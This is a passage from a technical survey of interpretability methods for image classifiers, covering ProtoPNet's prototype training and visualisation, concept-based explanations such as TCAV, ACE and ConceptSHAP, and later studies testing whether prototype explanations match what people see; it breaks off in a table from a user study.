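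Wrong-class prototypes can move furthest when δ is about 0.44, and even then by slightly less than a fifth of r. At that δ, correct-class prototypes can move by a fifth of r and must start within 0.75 of the photograph's nearest patch. Because the limit is proportional to r, the closer a prototype is to its patch, the less it can move. A prototype 0.04 away from its patch, like the woodpecker's head, could move by only 0.008.

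With ten prototypes per class, the theorem requires a large gap of 2Δ, which lies between 13.9 and 16.2 depending on δ. The two woodpecker logits in the worked example are 15.9 apart, and some third species may have come closer to the winner. In the 2018 draft, Lincoln's sparrow beat Henslow's sparrow by 22.7 to 14.9, a gap of 7.8. That network had 12 prototypes per class, for which the theorem requires a gap of at least 16.6. These logits come from finished networks with slightly different weights, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that many correct and fairly clear predictions fall outside the guarantee. Projection may still leave those predictions unchanged.

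The assumption about the weights matters little at the first projection, when the weights are 1 and −0.5, because these rank the classes in the same order as 1 and 0. After the head has been trained separately, the weights differ from one prototype to the next and the assumption holds only approximately.

The guarantee also concerns the label alone. A person who looks at the picture may still misread what the prototype responds to.

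### Stage three: fitting the last layer

Once the prototypes are in place, Chen and colleagues freeze them together with the encoder and train only the head, minimising

CrossEntropy + λ Σ_k Σ_{j: pⱼ not of class k} |w(k, j)|

where w(k, j) is the weight between prototype j and class k, and λ is 0.0001. The problem is convex, which means that any minimum the search finds is as good as every other. The penalty applies only to weights between a prototype and the classes it does not belong to. It pulls them from −0.5 towards 0, because Chen and colleagues want to avoid explanations of the form "this bird is a sparrow because it does not look like a warbler".

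With 2,000 prototypes, each logit depends on 2,000 similarities and 2,000 weights. Carmichael and colleagues count these as an explanation of 4,000 elements, compared with 20 when one considers only the class's own ten prototypes. A reader can reasonably ignore the other 3,980 if the weights on other classes' prototypes are close to zero.

This stage also recovers accuracy after projection without moving the prototypes. According to Carmichael and colleagues, the original code repeats it five times, with 20 passes through the training data each time. Further gradient descent on the encoder changes the latent patches, so the stored vectors no longer match them exactly. Training therefore has to end with a projection and a final fit of the head.

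### How a vector becomes a picture

A projected prototype is equal to one cell in a 7 by 7 grid of latent patches, but the user sees a rectangle cut out of a photograph. To find this rectangle, Chen and colleagues run the source photograph through the network and compute the prototype's similarity to every latent patch. They enlarge the resulting 7 by 7 map to the size of the photograph with bicubic interpolation, which fills in smooth values between the cells. Then they draw the smallest rectangle that contains every pixel with a value above the enlarged map's 95th percentile.

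A new photograph goes through the same procedure, so the user can compare two rectangles and see a heatmap for each match. Chen and colleagues stress that, unlike Zhou and colleagues' class maps, each heatmap belongs to a single prototype and so connects a region with a particular stored part.

The percentile determines much of what the user sees. The top 5% of a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels is about 2,500 pixels. Each cell of the grid corresponds to 32 by 32, or 1,024, pixels, so the rectangle covers at least the area of about two and a half cells, even if only one cell matched. The threshold is also relative to the photograph, so a prototype that matches nothing well still gets a rectangle around its best match, and the user can tell that the match is poor only from the similarity score. If two distant regions match about equally well, the rectangle has to include both and everything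 between them.

Carmichael and colleagues point out that Chen and colleagues gave no justification for this way of drawing. The method assumes that a cell in the top left of the grid describes the top left of the photograph. Researchers later disputed this assumption, along with much else about what the prototypes mean.

### Accuracy in 2019

Chen and colleagues tested ProtoPNet with six encoders on the cropped bird photographs. For each encoder, they also trained a baseline, the same network with an ordinary head.

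| Encoder | ProtoPNet | Baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 76.1% | 74.6% | +1.5 |
| VGG19 | 78.0% | 75.1% | +2.9 |
| ResNet-34 | 79.2% | 82.3% | −3.1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.0% | 81.5% | −3.5 |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.2% | 80.5% | −0.3 |
| DenseNet-161 | 80.1% | 82.2% | −2.1 |

ProtoPNet's accuracy was at most 3.5 points below its baseline's, and it was higher with the two oldest encoders. ProtoPNet seems to raise the accuracy of weak encoders and lower that of strong ones, since its results vary by about four points across encoders, compared with almost eight for the baselines.

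These accuracy comparisons depend heavily on the baseline. In the draft, ProtoPNet with VGG16 reached 74.5% on cropped bird images, 1.9 points below the 76.4% that other researchers had reported for an ordinary VGG16. In the final paper, both numbers had changed and ProtoPNet was 1.5 points ahead. Differences this small are weak evidence of how much accuracy is lost by making a model interpretable.

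Each logit is a sum of points, so one can add the logits of several ProtoPNets and still trace the total back to individual prototypes. Three networks combined reached 84.8% accuracy on cropped bird photographs, but their explanation draws on 30 prototypes per species. The best accuracy was 80.8% on full bird photographs and 91.4% on Stanford Cars, a collection of photographs of 196 car models.

The draft had a medical case study instead of the cars. Chen and colleagues trained a ProtoPNet on 1,520 mammograms to distinguish malignant from benign tumours. It classified 82.6% of the test images correctly, compared with a published 84.0% for VGG16. They chose the task because a doctor needs to know why a system classifies a tumour as malignant.

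The bird results are probably somewhat too high. Carmichael and colleagues inspected the code and found no validation set, the separate group of images that researchers normally use to choose settings and decide when to stop training. Instead, the code measured accuracy on the test photographs during training, and this influenced when training stopped. With about 5,800 test photographs, an accuracy near 80% has a standard error of about half a percentage point, so stopping at a favourable moment can easily raise the measured accuracy a little. Carmichael and colleagues came close to the published accuracies with the original code and instructions but could not reproduce them. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) reports 78.3% for a ProtoPNet trained for 30 epochs (passes through the data), which is within the range of the original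 results.

In *Cosine Similarity is Almost All You Need (for Prototypical-Part Models)*, Moffett, Willard and colleagues find that networks of this kind are very sensitive to their training settings. Two of these researchers, Barnett and Rudin, also worked on the original ProtoPNet. In *This Looks Better than That*, automatically searching for good settings and measuring similarity by angle instead of distance gave the original ProtoPNet the best bird accuracy of any prototypical-part network up to 2024. The 2019 figures therefore reflect that year's tuning as well as the design, which can achieve better results.

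### Interpretability by example

*This looks like what?* (2025), a review of the field, gives three reasons for calling ProtoPNet interpretable: the head is a simple linear model, the decision depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful and representative parts of the data. The first two follow from the architecture, but the third is an empirical claim that the architecture does not guarantee. Projection ties each prototype to a real photograph, but the prototype may still show background, such as twigs or sky.

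Chen and colleagues supported the third claim with pictures. The training and test patches nearest to one prototype all contain the white chest of a parakeet auklet, and those nearest to another contain the body of a lazuli bunting. They also found that the prototypes nearest to a given photograph mostly belonged to the right species. The exceptions often made sense. For example, one of the three prototypes nearest to a photograph of a cardinal was the red body of a summer tanager.

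Such examples make the claim plausible, but they do not show how often it holds among the 2,000 prototypes. Chen and colleagues explained in the draft that they did not attempt to measure this because the best-known method at the time compared a network's channels with a collection of labelled visual concepts, which lacked the fine details that distinguish birds. They instead examined the reasoning process, which they considered similar to how ornithologists explain an identification. They did not test whether people understood the prototypes or could use them to predict the network's answers.

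In the reviews that NeurIPS (2019) published, one reviewer called the interpretation results "a bit weak" because only one figure compared them with other methods, using a single example. Another asked how the researchers chose ten prototypes per class, when people probably look at fewer regions, and why they chose this particular distance measure. Two of the three reviewers raised their assessments after reading the researchers' reply.

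Chen and colleagues themselves reported one kind of failure, which is that some prototypes show background. In the draft, a patch of green behind a downy woodpecker matched the green behind a bay-breasted warbler and a ruby-throated hummingbird. Greenery is weak evidence, because it makes a woodland bird more likely than a seabird but doesn't distinguish between woodland species. *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks* (Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2022) also lists sky, sea and foliage among the things that end up as prototypes.

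To remove background prototypes, Chen and colleagues pruned the network after projection. They discarded a prototype if the training patches closest to it came from a mixture of species, on the assumption that a part found across species is probably background. But this rule tests whether a pattern is specific to one species, which isn't quite the same as belonging to the bird. It would keep a background that appears with only one species, and it could discard a real wing. In the draft, for example, the wing of a yellow-bellied flycatcher closely matched wing prototypes of two vireos and another flycatcher.

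## 2018–2020: Finding the concepts of a class in a finished network

ProtoPNet explains only networks built and trained in its particular way. To explain an existing classifier, researchers have to work with the activations it already produces. They first tested whether a concept they had chosen affected the classifier's predictions of a class, and then automated the search for concepts.

### Testing a concept that someone supplies

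*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced TCAV, short for "testing with concept activation vectors". The user collects photographs that show a concept, such as striped objects, and a set of random photographs, then records the network's activations for both sets at a chosen layer. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets of activations with a flat boundary. The concept activation vector v is at right angles to that boundary and points towards the striped side.

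For each photograph x of a class, say zebras, the method then calculates how the logit would change if the activations moved a tiny step along the arrow:

S(x) = ∇h(a) · v

Here a stands for the activations of x, and h for the rest of the network, from the chosen layer to the zebra logit. The gradient ∇h(a) lists how fast the logit rises with each activation. The TCAV score is the share of the class's photographs whose logit rises along the arrow:

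TCAV = (class images with S(x) > 0) / (all class images)

In an invented example, the layer has two activations and the concept vector is (0.6, 0.8).

| Zebra photograph | Gradient | S(x) | Logit rises? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | 2.0 | yes |
| 2 | (−1, 2) | 1.0 | yes |
| 3 | (0.5, 0) | 0.3 | yes |
| 4 | (1, −0.5) | 0.2 | yes |
| 5 | (−4, −2) | −4.0 | no |

The score is 4/5, or 0.8, even though the average sensitivity is slightly negative (−0.1), because only the sign of each S(x) counts. Kim and colleagues mention that one could use a measure that includes the size of each S(x).

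The choice of layer also limits the score. In the toy network from the first section, the head is a weighted sum, so its gradient is the same for every photograph and the score can only be 0 or 1. A score in between is possible only at an earlier layer, where the part of the network that follows is not linear.

Any set of images, even a meaningless one, yields a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the training, typically 500 times, with new random photographs each time. They accept a concept only if a t-test shows that its scores differ from 0.5. At one layer, "dotted" scored high for zebras but failed this test.

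Some results matched common sense, such as the importance of red for fire engines. Others revealed biases, including a strong link between "female" and the class "apron". In a network that grades diabetic eye disease, a type of aneurysm scored relatively high for the mild grade, although doctors associate it with the next grade up. The network did often grade mild cases too severely.

For a stricter test, Kim and colleagues wrote captions on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks on versions with different shares of wrong captions. They then removed the captions from the test photographs. If a network's accuracy stayed high, it must have relied on the picture. All four networks relied mainly on the picture for cabs, but for cucumbers this varied between networks, and the TCAV scores matched both results. Fifty people who used heatmaps to judge whether a network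 relied on the picture or the caption were right 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

### How steady the score is

The concept vector changes from run to run because the random photographs do. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, proved that the variance of the vector is roughly proportional to 1/N, where N is the number of random images. But the variance of the TCAV score often stops falling as N grows. They attribute this to images whose sensitivity is close to zero, like photograph 4 in the example. Turning the vector by about eleven degrees makes that photograph's sensitivity negative, and the score drops from 0.8 to 0.6. They recommend averaging several runs with a modest number of random images each instead of using all the images in one run.

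*FastCAV* (Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues, 2025) speeds up repeated runs. It points the vector from the mean of all the activations to the mean of the concept examples' activations, without training a classifier. This was 46.4 times faster on average and led to similar conclusions in TCAV.

Averaging does not help when results conflict between layers. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, computed scores for "striped" in a ResNet-50. Scores from a late layer suggested that stripes support the labels "tiger" and "leopard", while those from earlier layers suggested no effect. They compared layers for 16 concepts and six ImageNet classes, and in 14% of the cases the results from at least a quarter of the layers contradicted the majority.

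A concept vector can also capture something other than the concept it is named after. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network on artificial images in which only triangles could be red. The concept "red" then had a high score for the class "striped triangles", although colour was not part of the class definition. They consider this score misleading, because the network recognised every striped triangle in the test set. But this accuracy does not prove the score misleading, because red was a valid clue to a triangle here and a network could use it without making mistakes. The score alone cannot separate the effect of red from that of triangles.

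A concept's vector also depends on the example images used to build it. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) used the same network to build two vectors for each of 32 concepts, one from each of two labelled photo collections. The average cosine similarity between the two vectors for a concept was below 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Two people who test the same concept with different examples may therefore be testing quite different directions.

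Even if the scores are perfectly steady, researchers get them only for the concepts they think to test. Someone studying the class "basketball" would probably collect pictures of balls and hoops, and might never test jerseys. Kim and colleagues ended their paper by suggesting that researchers look for ways to identify concepts automatically.

### ACE: from segments to concepts

Ghorbani and colleagues, a group that included Kim and another of the TCAV researchers, did this with a method called ACE (automated concept-based explanation). They set three requirements for a concept:

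- Meaningfulness: an example of the concept makes sense on its own, and different people attach similar meanings to it. A single pixel would fail, while a patch of fur might pass.
- Coherency: the examples look similar to each other and different from examples of other concepts.
- Importance: the correct prediction requires the concept.

They applied ACE to Inception-V3 and 100 randomly chosen ImageNet classes. For each class, it works as follows:

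1. Take 50 random training photographs of the class.
2. Cut each photograph into 15, then 50, then 80 segments with SLIC, a fast algorithm that groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour. The different sizes are meant to capture objects, their parts and textures.
3. Enlarge each segment to the size that the network accepts, fill the rest of the frame with grey, and record the activations at a late layer called "mixed_8".
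4. Sort the segments into 25 clusters with k-means, which assigns each segment to the nearest of 25 centres, moves each centre to the mean of its segments, and repeats.
5. Keep the 40 segments closest to each centre, and drop clusters that are too small or come from too few photographs.
6. Use the segments of each remaining cluster as the examples for TCAV, and rank the clusters by their scores.

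Clustering removes the need for a person to collect the striped objects. It relies on an earlier finding that images with similar activations in the late layers of such networks also tend to look similar to people.

The method discards most of the segments it cuts out. Fifty photographs with 145 segments each give 7,250 segments, and the method keeps at most 25 clusters of 40 segments, which is 1,000 segments or about 14%. A cluster must also be common, which means that its segments come from more than half of the photographs, come from more than a quarter and number more than 50, or number more than 100. These counts must refer to the clusters before trimming, since no cluster has more than 40 segments afterwards.

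The ranking does not quite measure importance, the third requirement, because TCAV shows only whether a small step towards the concept raises the logit. Adding a stripe might raise the zebra logit in every photograph even if the network could recognise zebras without any stripes. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore tested importance separately.

### What people saw in the concepts

Ghorbani and colleagues tested coherency with an intruder test, in which people look for the one image out of six that does not belong. Thirty participants answered 15 questions about ACE's concepts and 15 about hand-labelled concepts. They found the intruder 99% of the time for ACE's concepts and 97% of the time for the hand-labelled ones.

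Both results are so close to 100% that the test can hardly distinguish good concepts from very good ones. ACE also had an advantage because it had already removed the segments that fit a cluster least well. The result therefore shows only that the core of a cluster looks uniform to people.

In the test of meaningfulness, 30 participants saw four segments of one concept next to four random segments from the same class and chose the more meaningful set. They picked the concept 95.6% of the time. This test also partly measures coherency, since four similar pictures look more meaningful than four unrelated ones.

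The participants then described their choice in one word, which is a better test of shared meaning. On average, 56% used the most common word or a synonym. For one concept, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and eight wrote "face" or "head". A concept's name is therefore partly a guess, even when everyone agrees that its examples belong together.

### Removing, adding and stitching

Ghorbani and colleagues also tested whether the concepts affected the network's predictions, which the tests with people had not involved. They took 1,000 validation photographs from the same 100 classes, cut them into segments, and matched each segment to the closest concept. They then removed concepts from the photographs, starting with the most important. After they removed the top five, the network misclassified more than 80% of the photographs it had previously classified correctly. When they started from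 nothing and added the top five, the network recovered roughly 80% of its original accuracy.

Random and reversed orders served as comparisons. They help separate a concept's importance from the damage that removing any segment does, but they do not control for area. If the top concepts cover more of the photograph than the others, part of the effect comes from removing more pixels.

For the basketball class, TCAV ranked jerseys above the ball. The number of jerseys in the training photographs was offered afterwards as an explanation for this ranking, but it does not show that the network learned to use jerseys, only that it could have.

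More direct evidence comes from collages. For each class, Ghorbani and colleagues scattered examples of the four most important concepts at random on a blank image, 100 times over, and asked what the network would call the result. In 20 classes, including "zebra", the network gave the right label to more than 80% of the collages. In more than half of the classes, it was right more than 40% of the time. A random guess among 1,000 classes would be right 0.1% of the time. (The paper prints 0.001%, which is the correct fraction with a stray percent sign.)

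Jerseys, zebra skin and the pattern of a king snake all seemed to be enough for the network to assign the matching labels without the usual arrangement of parts. This fits the high scores of the synthetic images that had several ostrich heads and no bodies. However, each collage contains examples of four concepts, so its label does not show how much each concept contributed.

### What ACE loses or distorts

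Each step of ACE can introduce errors. A segment on a grey background looks unlike the images in ImageNet, and its activations may partly reflect the grey area or the outline of the cut. Posada-Moreno, Kreisköther and colleagues (2023), in *Scale-Preserving Automatic Concept Extraction (SPACE)*, point out that SLIC tends to cut along edges and so removes the context around them. They were interested in factory inspection, where a curve or an edge may itself be the defect.

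Enlarging the segments to the same size also hides differences in scale. Ghorbani and colleagues present it as a strength that their method put two car windows in the same concept, although one was twice as big as the other. But for a network that inspects metal parts, the size of a hole can decide whether the part is faulty. Posada-Moreno and colleagues instead cut photographs into equal squares and repeat each square until it fills the frame. This preserves the scale, although a tiled image is also an unusual input.

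The clustering assigns each segment to only one concept. In the toy network, the top-left latent patch contained both a muzzle and a brown-and-white coat. If a segment like this goes to the muzzle cluster, its coat doesn't count as an example of any concept. Later researchers describe k-means as a very restrictive dictionary, in which each segment can use only one entry.

The user also has to choose a layer and a number of clusters. Ghorbani and colleagues chose "mixed_8" because it seemed the best compromise between earlier layers, which were better at matching colours and textures, and later ones, which were better at matching objects. In *ConceptExplainer*, Huang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) also used 50 photographs per class and the same three segment counts, but chose the layer "mixed4c" and 10 clusters. Either choice is acceptable, but they can yield different concepts for the same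 class, and Nicolson and colleagues' results on layers suggest that the ranking may change too.

The frequency rule has a similar drawback. It sensibly removes a patch of grass that appears in only one police van photograph, but it would also remove a rare cue that fully determines the label whenever it occurs. ACE ranks only the patterns that are common in a class, so it leaves out uncommon ones even when they are decisive.

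Ghorbani and colleagues report some incoherent concepts, though never among the top five for a class. They also found apparent duplicates, such as one class's three separate concepts for wavy, calm and shiny water, all with similarly high scores. They could not tell whether the network treats these surfaces differently or the clustering had split one concept into three. To address ACE's shortcomings, Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020) replaced the clustering with matrix factorisation in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*. Fel and colleagues built CRAFT on the same idea.

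### Are the concepts enough?

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* that ten concepts can all have high TCAV scores and still not be enough to explain a network's predictions. They also object that TCAV considers only small changes to the activations, so it can miss concepts that matter in combination.

Their example is the logical operation XOR. Suppose a network answers "yes" if an image contains either stripes or dots, but not both. Adding stripes then raises the output for "yes" when there are no dots and lowers it when there are. If each pattern occurs independently in half of the images, these effects cancel out. A score based on the share of images where the output rises would then be about 0.5, as for a random direction, even though nobody could predict the answer without knowing whether stripes are present.

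Yeh and colleagues therefore measure how well one can recover the correct label from the concepts alone. For each latent patch, they calculate the inner product with every concept vector, which is large when the patch points in the concept's direction, and set small values to zero. A small network g learns to turn these concept scores back into activations. The original head, which stays unchanged, then classifies the result. The completeness score is

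η = (accuracy from concepts − chance) / (original accuracy − chance)

where the accuracy from concepts is the best that any g can achieve. In practice, they train a g with 500 hidden units. Suppose that a network with 50 classes is right 90% of the time, and 80% of the time when it has only the concept scores. Chance is 2%, so η = (0.80 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02), or about 0.89. In the XOR example, either pattern alone gives an η of 0, and both together give 1.

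A high η means that the concepts contain enough information to predict the label. It does not prove that the original network predicts the label in the same way, because g can learn a different way to combine the concept scores. It also does not mean that the concepts are understandable. Enough arbitrary directions would also reach a high η, since together they determine the activations almost completely. Yeh and colleagues accept this, and suggest that complete but incomprehensible concepts may mean that the network relies on things that are hard to explain.

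The score also compares predictions with the true labels rather than with the network's own outputs, so a set of concepts can score well without reproducing the network's mistakes, which are often what a user wants to understand. Kůr and colleagues avoid this by defining completeness as how closely the best possible new head could reproduce the network's outputs from the concepts. The error of that head is at most the error from rebuilding the activations and using the original head, so their earlier bound on the second error also applies to completeness.

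Yeh and colleagues also search for concepts that score well. They adjust the concept vectors and g together to maximise the probability of the correct labels. Additional terms in the objective pull each vector towards its most similar latent patches, so that people can recognise the concept, and push different vectors apart. Unlike ACE, this produces one set of concepts for all classes.

They tested the search on artificial images containing up to 15 shapes, of which only five affected the labels. Each method had to return five concepts, and eight graduate students per method named the shape they saw in each. The students identified all five relevant shapes with the new method, but an average of only 3.0 with ACE, partly because it returned the same shape more than once. With plain k-means, which leaves out ACE's ranking, they identified 3.75. The labels included several XOR rules, which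 TCAV handles badly because of how it is designed, so the gap may be smaller for ordinary photographs.

### Dividing the credit

Completeness belongs to a set of concepts, so it does not reveal which of them matter. To divide it up, Yeh and colleagues use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing the proceeds of joint work. They call the result ConceptSHAP. One adds the concepts in some order, notes how much η rises when concept i joins, and averages this rise over all possible orders. For m concepts, this gives

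sᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m! ] × [ η(S with i) − η(S) ]

where S runs over every set of concepts that does not contain i, and |S| is its size.

In an invented example, jerseys alone give an η of 0.8 for the class "basketball", balls alone give 0.6, and both together give 0.9. Jerseys add 0.8 if they come first and 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 if they come second, so their ConceptSHAP is the average, 0.55. Balls add 0.6 or 0.1, so theirs is 0.35. The two values add up to the total of 0.9. A test that only removed concepts would give jerseys 0.3 and balls 0.1, because each concept partly makes up for the loss of the other. In the XOR example, both patterns receive 0.5.

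The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies four conditions: the shares add up to the total, interchangeable concepts receive equal shares, a concept that never changes η receives nothing, and the shares for a weighted sum of two completeness scores are the same weighted sum of the shares for each score. To explain a single class, Yeh and colleagues calculate η only on photographs of that class. *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (2023) represents a concept by several directions and also defines importance so that it satisfies a completeness relation.

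The exact calculation quickly becomes impossible as the number of concepts grows. Yeh and colleagues found 53 concepts in an Inception-V3 that distinguishes 50 kinds of animals. Because 53 concepts have about nine quadrillion subsets, they estimated the values from a sample. One concept showed grass and was important for squirrels, rabbits and bobcats, whereas ACE would have had to find the grass separately in each class.

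A concept with a high ConceptSHAP does not always have a large effect on individual predictions. Yeh and colleagues also explained a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, and found two negative concepts. Adding phrases from the first concept to the reviews lowered the network's average score from 0.516 to 0.103, while adding phrases from the second lowered it only to 0.364. Yet the second had the higher ConceptSHAP, 0.306 against 0.280. Yeh and colleagues suspect that the second concept helps to identify mildly negative reviews, which the blunter phrases of the first do not cover.

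## 2021–2025: Do the prototypes mean what they appear to mean?

A ProtoPNet explanation pairs a crop of the new photograph with a crop of a training photograph, and it helps only if the user can tell what the two crops have in common.

In 2021, *This Looks Like That... Does it?* stated that such an explanation works only if ProtoPNet meets one condition, which is that it gives two patches a high similarity score if and only if they look similar to a person. Telling someone that one patch resembles another is informative only if that person would find them similar for the same reasons. Otherwise the person would have to interpret the activations behind the score, which come from an ordinary, opaque encoder. The researchers designed a separate experiment for each direction of this condition.

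### A head prototype that matches a stomach

If the statement holds, a high score implies a visible resemblance. To test this, the researchers took photographs that ProtoPNet classified correctly and chose a prototype with a sensible match, such as a head prototype that matched the bird's head. They then searched for small changes to the pixels that would increase

(average similarity in the new place) − (average similarity in the old place)

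The search could change each pixel value by at most 8/255, or about 3% of its range, which is too little for people to notice. After 40 steps, the head prototype matched the bird's stomach with a higher score than the real head had reached before the changes. ProtoPNet still assigned the correct species to the altered photographs.

The researchers tested this on 200 photographs, trying to move the match of each of the five highest-scoring prototypes. At least one of the five attempts succeeded for 99.5% of the photographs with a ResNet-18 encoder and for 93.0% with a ResNet-34. The success rate for a single prototype may be lower.

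The researchers did not find this result very surprising, because such carefully calculated noise does not arise by chance and also fools ordinary classifiers. We can infer little from it about how often an unaltered photograph gets a nonsensical match, but it shows that the label "head" describes the prototype's picture and not everything its vector can match.

One remedy is adversarial training, which adds this kind of noise to the training photographs. It cut the success rate to 34.0% for ResNet-18 and 27.0% for ResNet-34. However, it also lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs, from 75.8% to 56.3% for ResNet-18 and from 79.6% to 58.8% for ResNet-34. The researchers present their findings as a call for caution and do not dispute that prototypes are useful in general.

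### A clue that nobody can see

Conversely, patches that look the same to a person should get similar scores. The researchers tested this with JPEG compression, which makes image files smaller by discarding detail. They compressed the photographs of 100 of the 200 bird species, chosen at random, to a quality setting of 20%. Such a difference between species could arise by accident in a collection whose photographs came from different sources.

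The researchers trained ProtoPNet on a mixture of compressed and original photographs, then gave it both versions of the same test photograph. People can barely see the difference, but in the published examples the score of the best-matching prototype dropped sharply on the original. The scores did not all shrink by the same proportion, so different prototypes often scored highest.

Accuracy was 80–82% when the test photographs had the same compression as in training, and 45–50% without it. The photographs of the other 100 species were identical in both tests, so the whole loss came from the species with compressed training photographs. Their accuracy must have dropped by about twice as much as the overall figure, or roughly 63 to 72 points. When present, compression also helped the classifier by narrowing the options from 200 species to 100. This probably explains why accuracy with compression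 was higher than the 76–80% that the same encoders reached on ordinary photographs.

The model was therefore using compression as a shortcut, and the explanation did not show this. A user would have seen two similar wings and concluded that the wing was the reason for the classification.

Compressing a random half of the training images, whatever their species, made the scores much more stable but did not fully solve the problem. Accuracy on the original photographs was then 76–78%, at most about two points lower than with ordinary training. This remedy takes far less computation than adversarial training, but it works only if someone already suspects the compression.

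Even when the clue is visible, two crops usually share several properties. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* had already proposed a way to find out which of them matter. The method alters a photograph's contrast, saturation, hue, shape or texture, one at a time, and calculates

importance = similarity before the change − similarity after the change

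at the same location. To describe a prototype in general, it averages this difference over the training photographs. Photographs with a higher similarity count for more, so those that do not contain the part have little influence.

Some of the results would probably surprise a user. One prototype shows red webbed feet, but its score depended mainly on colour and little on shape. Another seems to show a red eye, but it also matched birds with black eyes, apparently because of the light and dark stripes around the eye. The method can correct such misreadings only for the five properties it tests, which do not include compression.

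### Where the match lies

A user also needs to know which part of the photograph produced the match. ProtoPNet enlarges its 7 by 7 map as if each cell depended only on the pixels directly beneath it, but in a deep encoder a cell's receptive field, the region that can influence its score, can cover the entire image. Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, point out that ProtoPNet's code calculates the receptive field but never uses it.

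In *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) call the resulting error "spatial explanation misalignment". They introduce metrics for it and a method that compensates for it in existing networks.

The enlarged map can therefore hide a shortcut. In *This looks more like that*, Gautam, Höhne and colleagues (2021) added a yellow square, like a sticky note, to every stop sign in the training set, then trained ProtoPNet to sort traffic signs into five classes. The network recognised 100% of the test stop signs with a square but only 6.5% of those without one.

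Deleting the two prototypes that seemed to have learned the square did not solve the problem. None of the ten heatmaps for the class clearly marked the square, but these two seemed to include part of it. Without them, accuracy on stop signs with the square fell to 21.6%, as expected if no other prototype had learned it. But when Gautam and colleagues refitted the last layer, accuracy on these signs rose again to 88.8%. On clean signs it was 38.2% both before and after the refit. The remaining eight prototypes must therefore also have carried information about the square, although their heatmaps did not clearly show it.

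To locate the evidence more precisely, Gautam and colleagues developed Prototypical Relevance Propagation (PRP), which traces a similarity score back to the pixels:

1. Assign the whole score to the latent patch that matched best.
2. Divide it among the channels of that patch, with larger shares for channels in which the patch and the prototype are closer.
3. Pass each share back through the encoder, layer by layer, in proportion to how much each input contributed, until it reaches the pixels.

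For example, if the squared differences in three channels were 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, the channels would receive about 89%, 10% and 1% of the score.

In a second network, trained with the square on only half of the stop signs, the PRP maps showed that all ten prototypes responded to the square to some degree. In another photo collection, 15–20% of the horse pictures carry a photographer's watermark. ProtoPNet's heatmap for one horse prototype covers the lower left corner of the picture, which contains both grass and text. The PRP map highlights parts of the text.

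The enlarged map can also suggest a shortcut that the network does not use. Xu-Darme and colleagues studied ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, a later network that arranges its prototypes in a decision tree. They hid up to 2% of a photograph's pixels, starting with those a map marked as most important, and measured how much of the similarity remained at the original location. If the map is right, hiding these pixels should make the similarity fall sharply.

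Xu-Darme and colleagues scored the maps on a scale where 200 means that hiding the marked pixels had no effect. For ProtoTree's bird prototypes, the enlarged map scored 196, so the pixels it marked hardly mattered to the match. PRP scored 153, and Smoothgrads, which averages a network's gradients over noisy copies of the image, scored 181. For ProtoPNet with a ResNet-50, the scores were closer together: 78 for the enlarged map, 62 for PRP and 74 for Smoothgrads. They suspect this is because they cropped the photographs for ProtoPNet, which makes it harder for any map to miss the bird.

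They then counted the prototypes that seemed to show background, meaning that less than 5% of the area the map marked was on the bird.

| Network and encoder | Enlarged map | Smoothgrads | PRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree, ResNet-50 | 35.4% | 8.7% | 0.5% |
| ProtoPNet, ResNet-50 | 2.0% | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| ProtoPNet, VGG19 | 15.4% | 11.4% | 10.0% |

More than a third of ProtoTree's prototypes appeared to show branches, sky or other background with the enlarged map, but only one did with PRP. For ProtoPNet with a VGG19, a tenth still showed background, so the choice of map does not explain every background prototype.

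The 0.5% figure probably understates the role of the background. It is based only on the 2% of pixels that PRP marks most strongly, but Xu-Darme and colleagues had to hide about 7% of the image for ProtoTree before the similarity fell below a fifth of its original value. Some of the other pixels that contribute to the match may well lie in the background. The result also depends heavily on the method, since Smoothgrads gives a figure 17 times as high for the same network.

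A sharper map does not necessarily make the meaning of a match clearer. *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* (Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues, 2022) compared ProtoPNet's and PRP's maps for several birds. For a red-breasted merganser, ProtoPNet's crop showed the back of the head, while PRP highlighted the beak. The researchers found that PRP tends to pick out nearby edges, and that its greater precision did not always make them more certain of what a prototype stood for.

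### What people conclude from the explanations

None of these experiments measured how people use the explanations. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested ProtoPNet, ProtoTree and two heatmap methods in 19 studies with 950 participants recruited online. (The lead researcher is Sunnie Kim, not the Been Kim who worked on TCAV.) The heatmap methods were GradCAM, which works on networks that are already trained, and BagNet, a network that adds up evidence from small regions of an image.

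In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In the other, they saw explanations for four possible classes and had to pick the correct class. The photographs showed birds, which most people cannot identify by species. Kim and colleagues also left out the species names, so participants had to rely on the explanations.

| Method | Correct predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | Correct class picked out of four |
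|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
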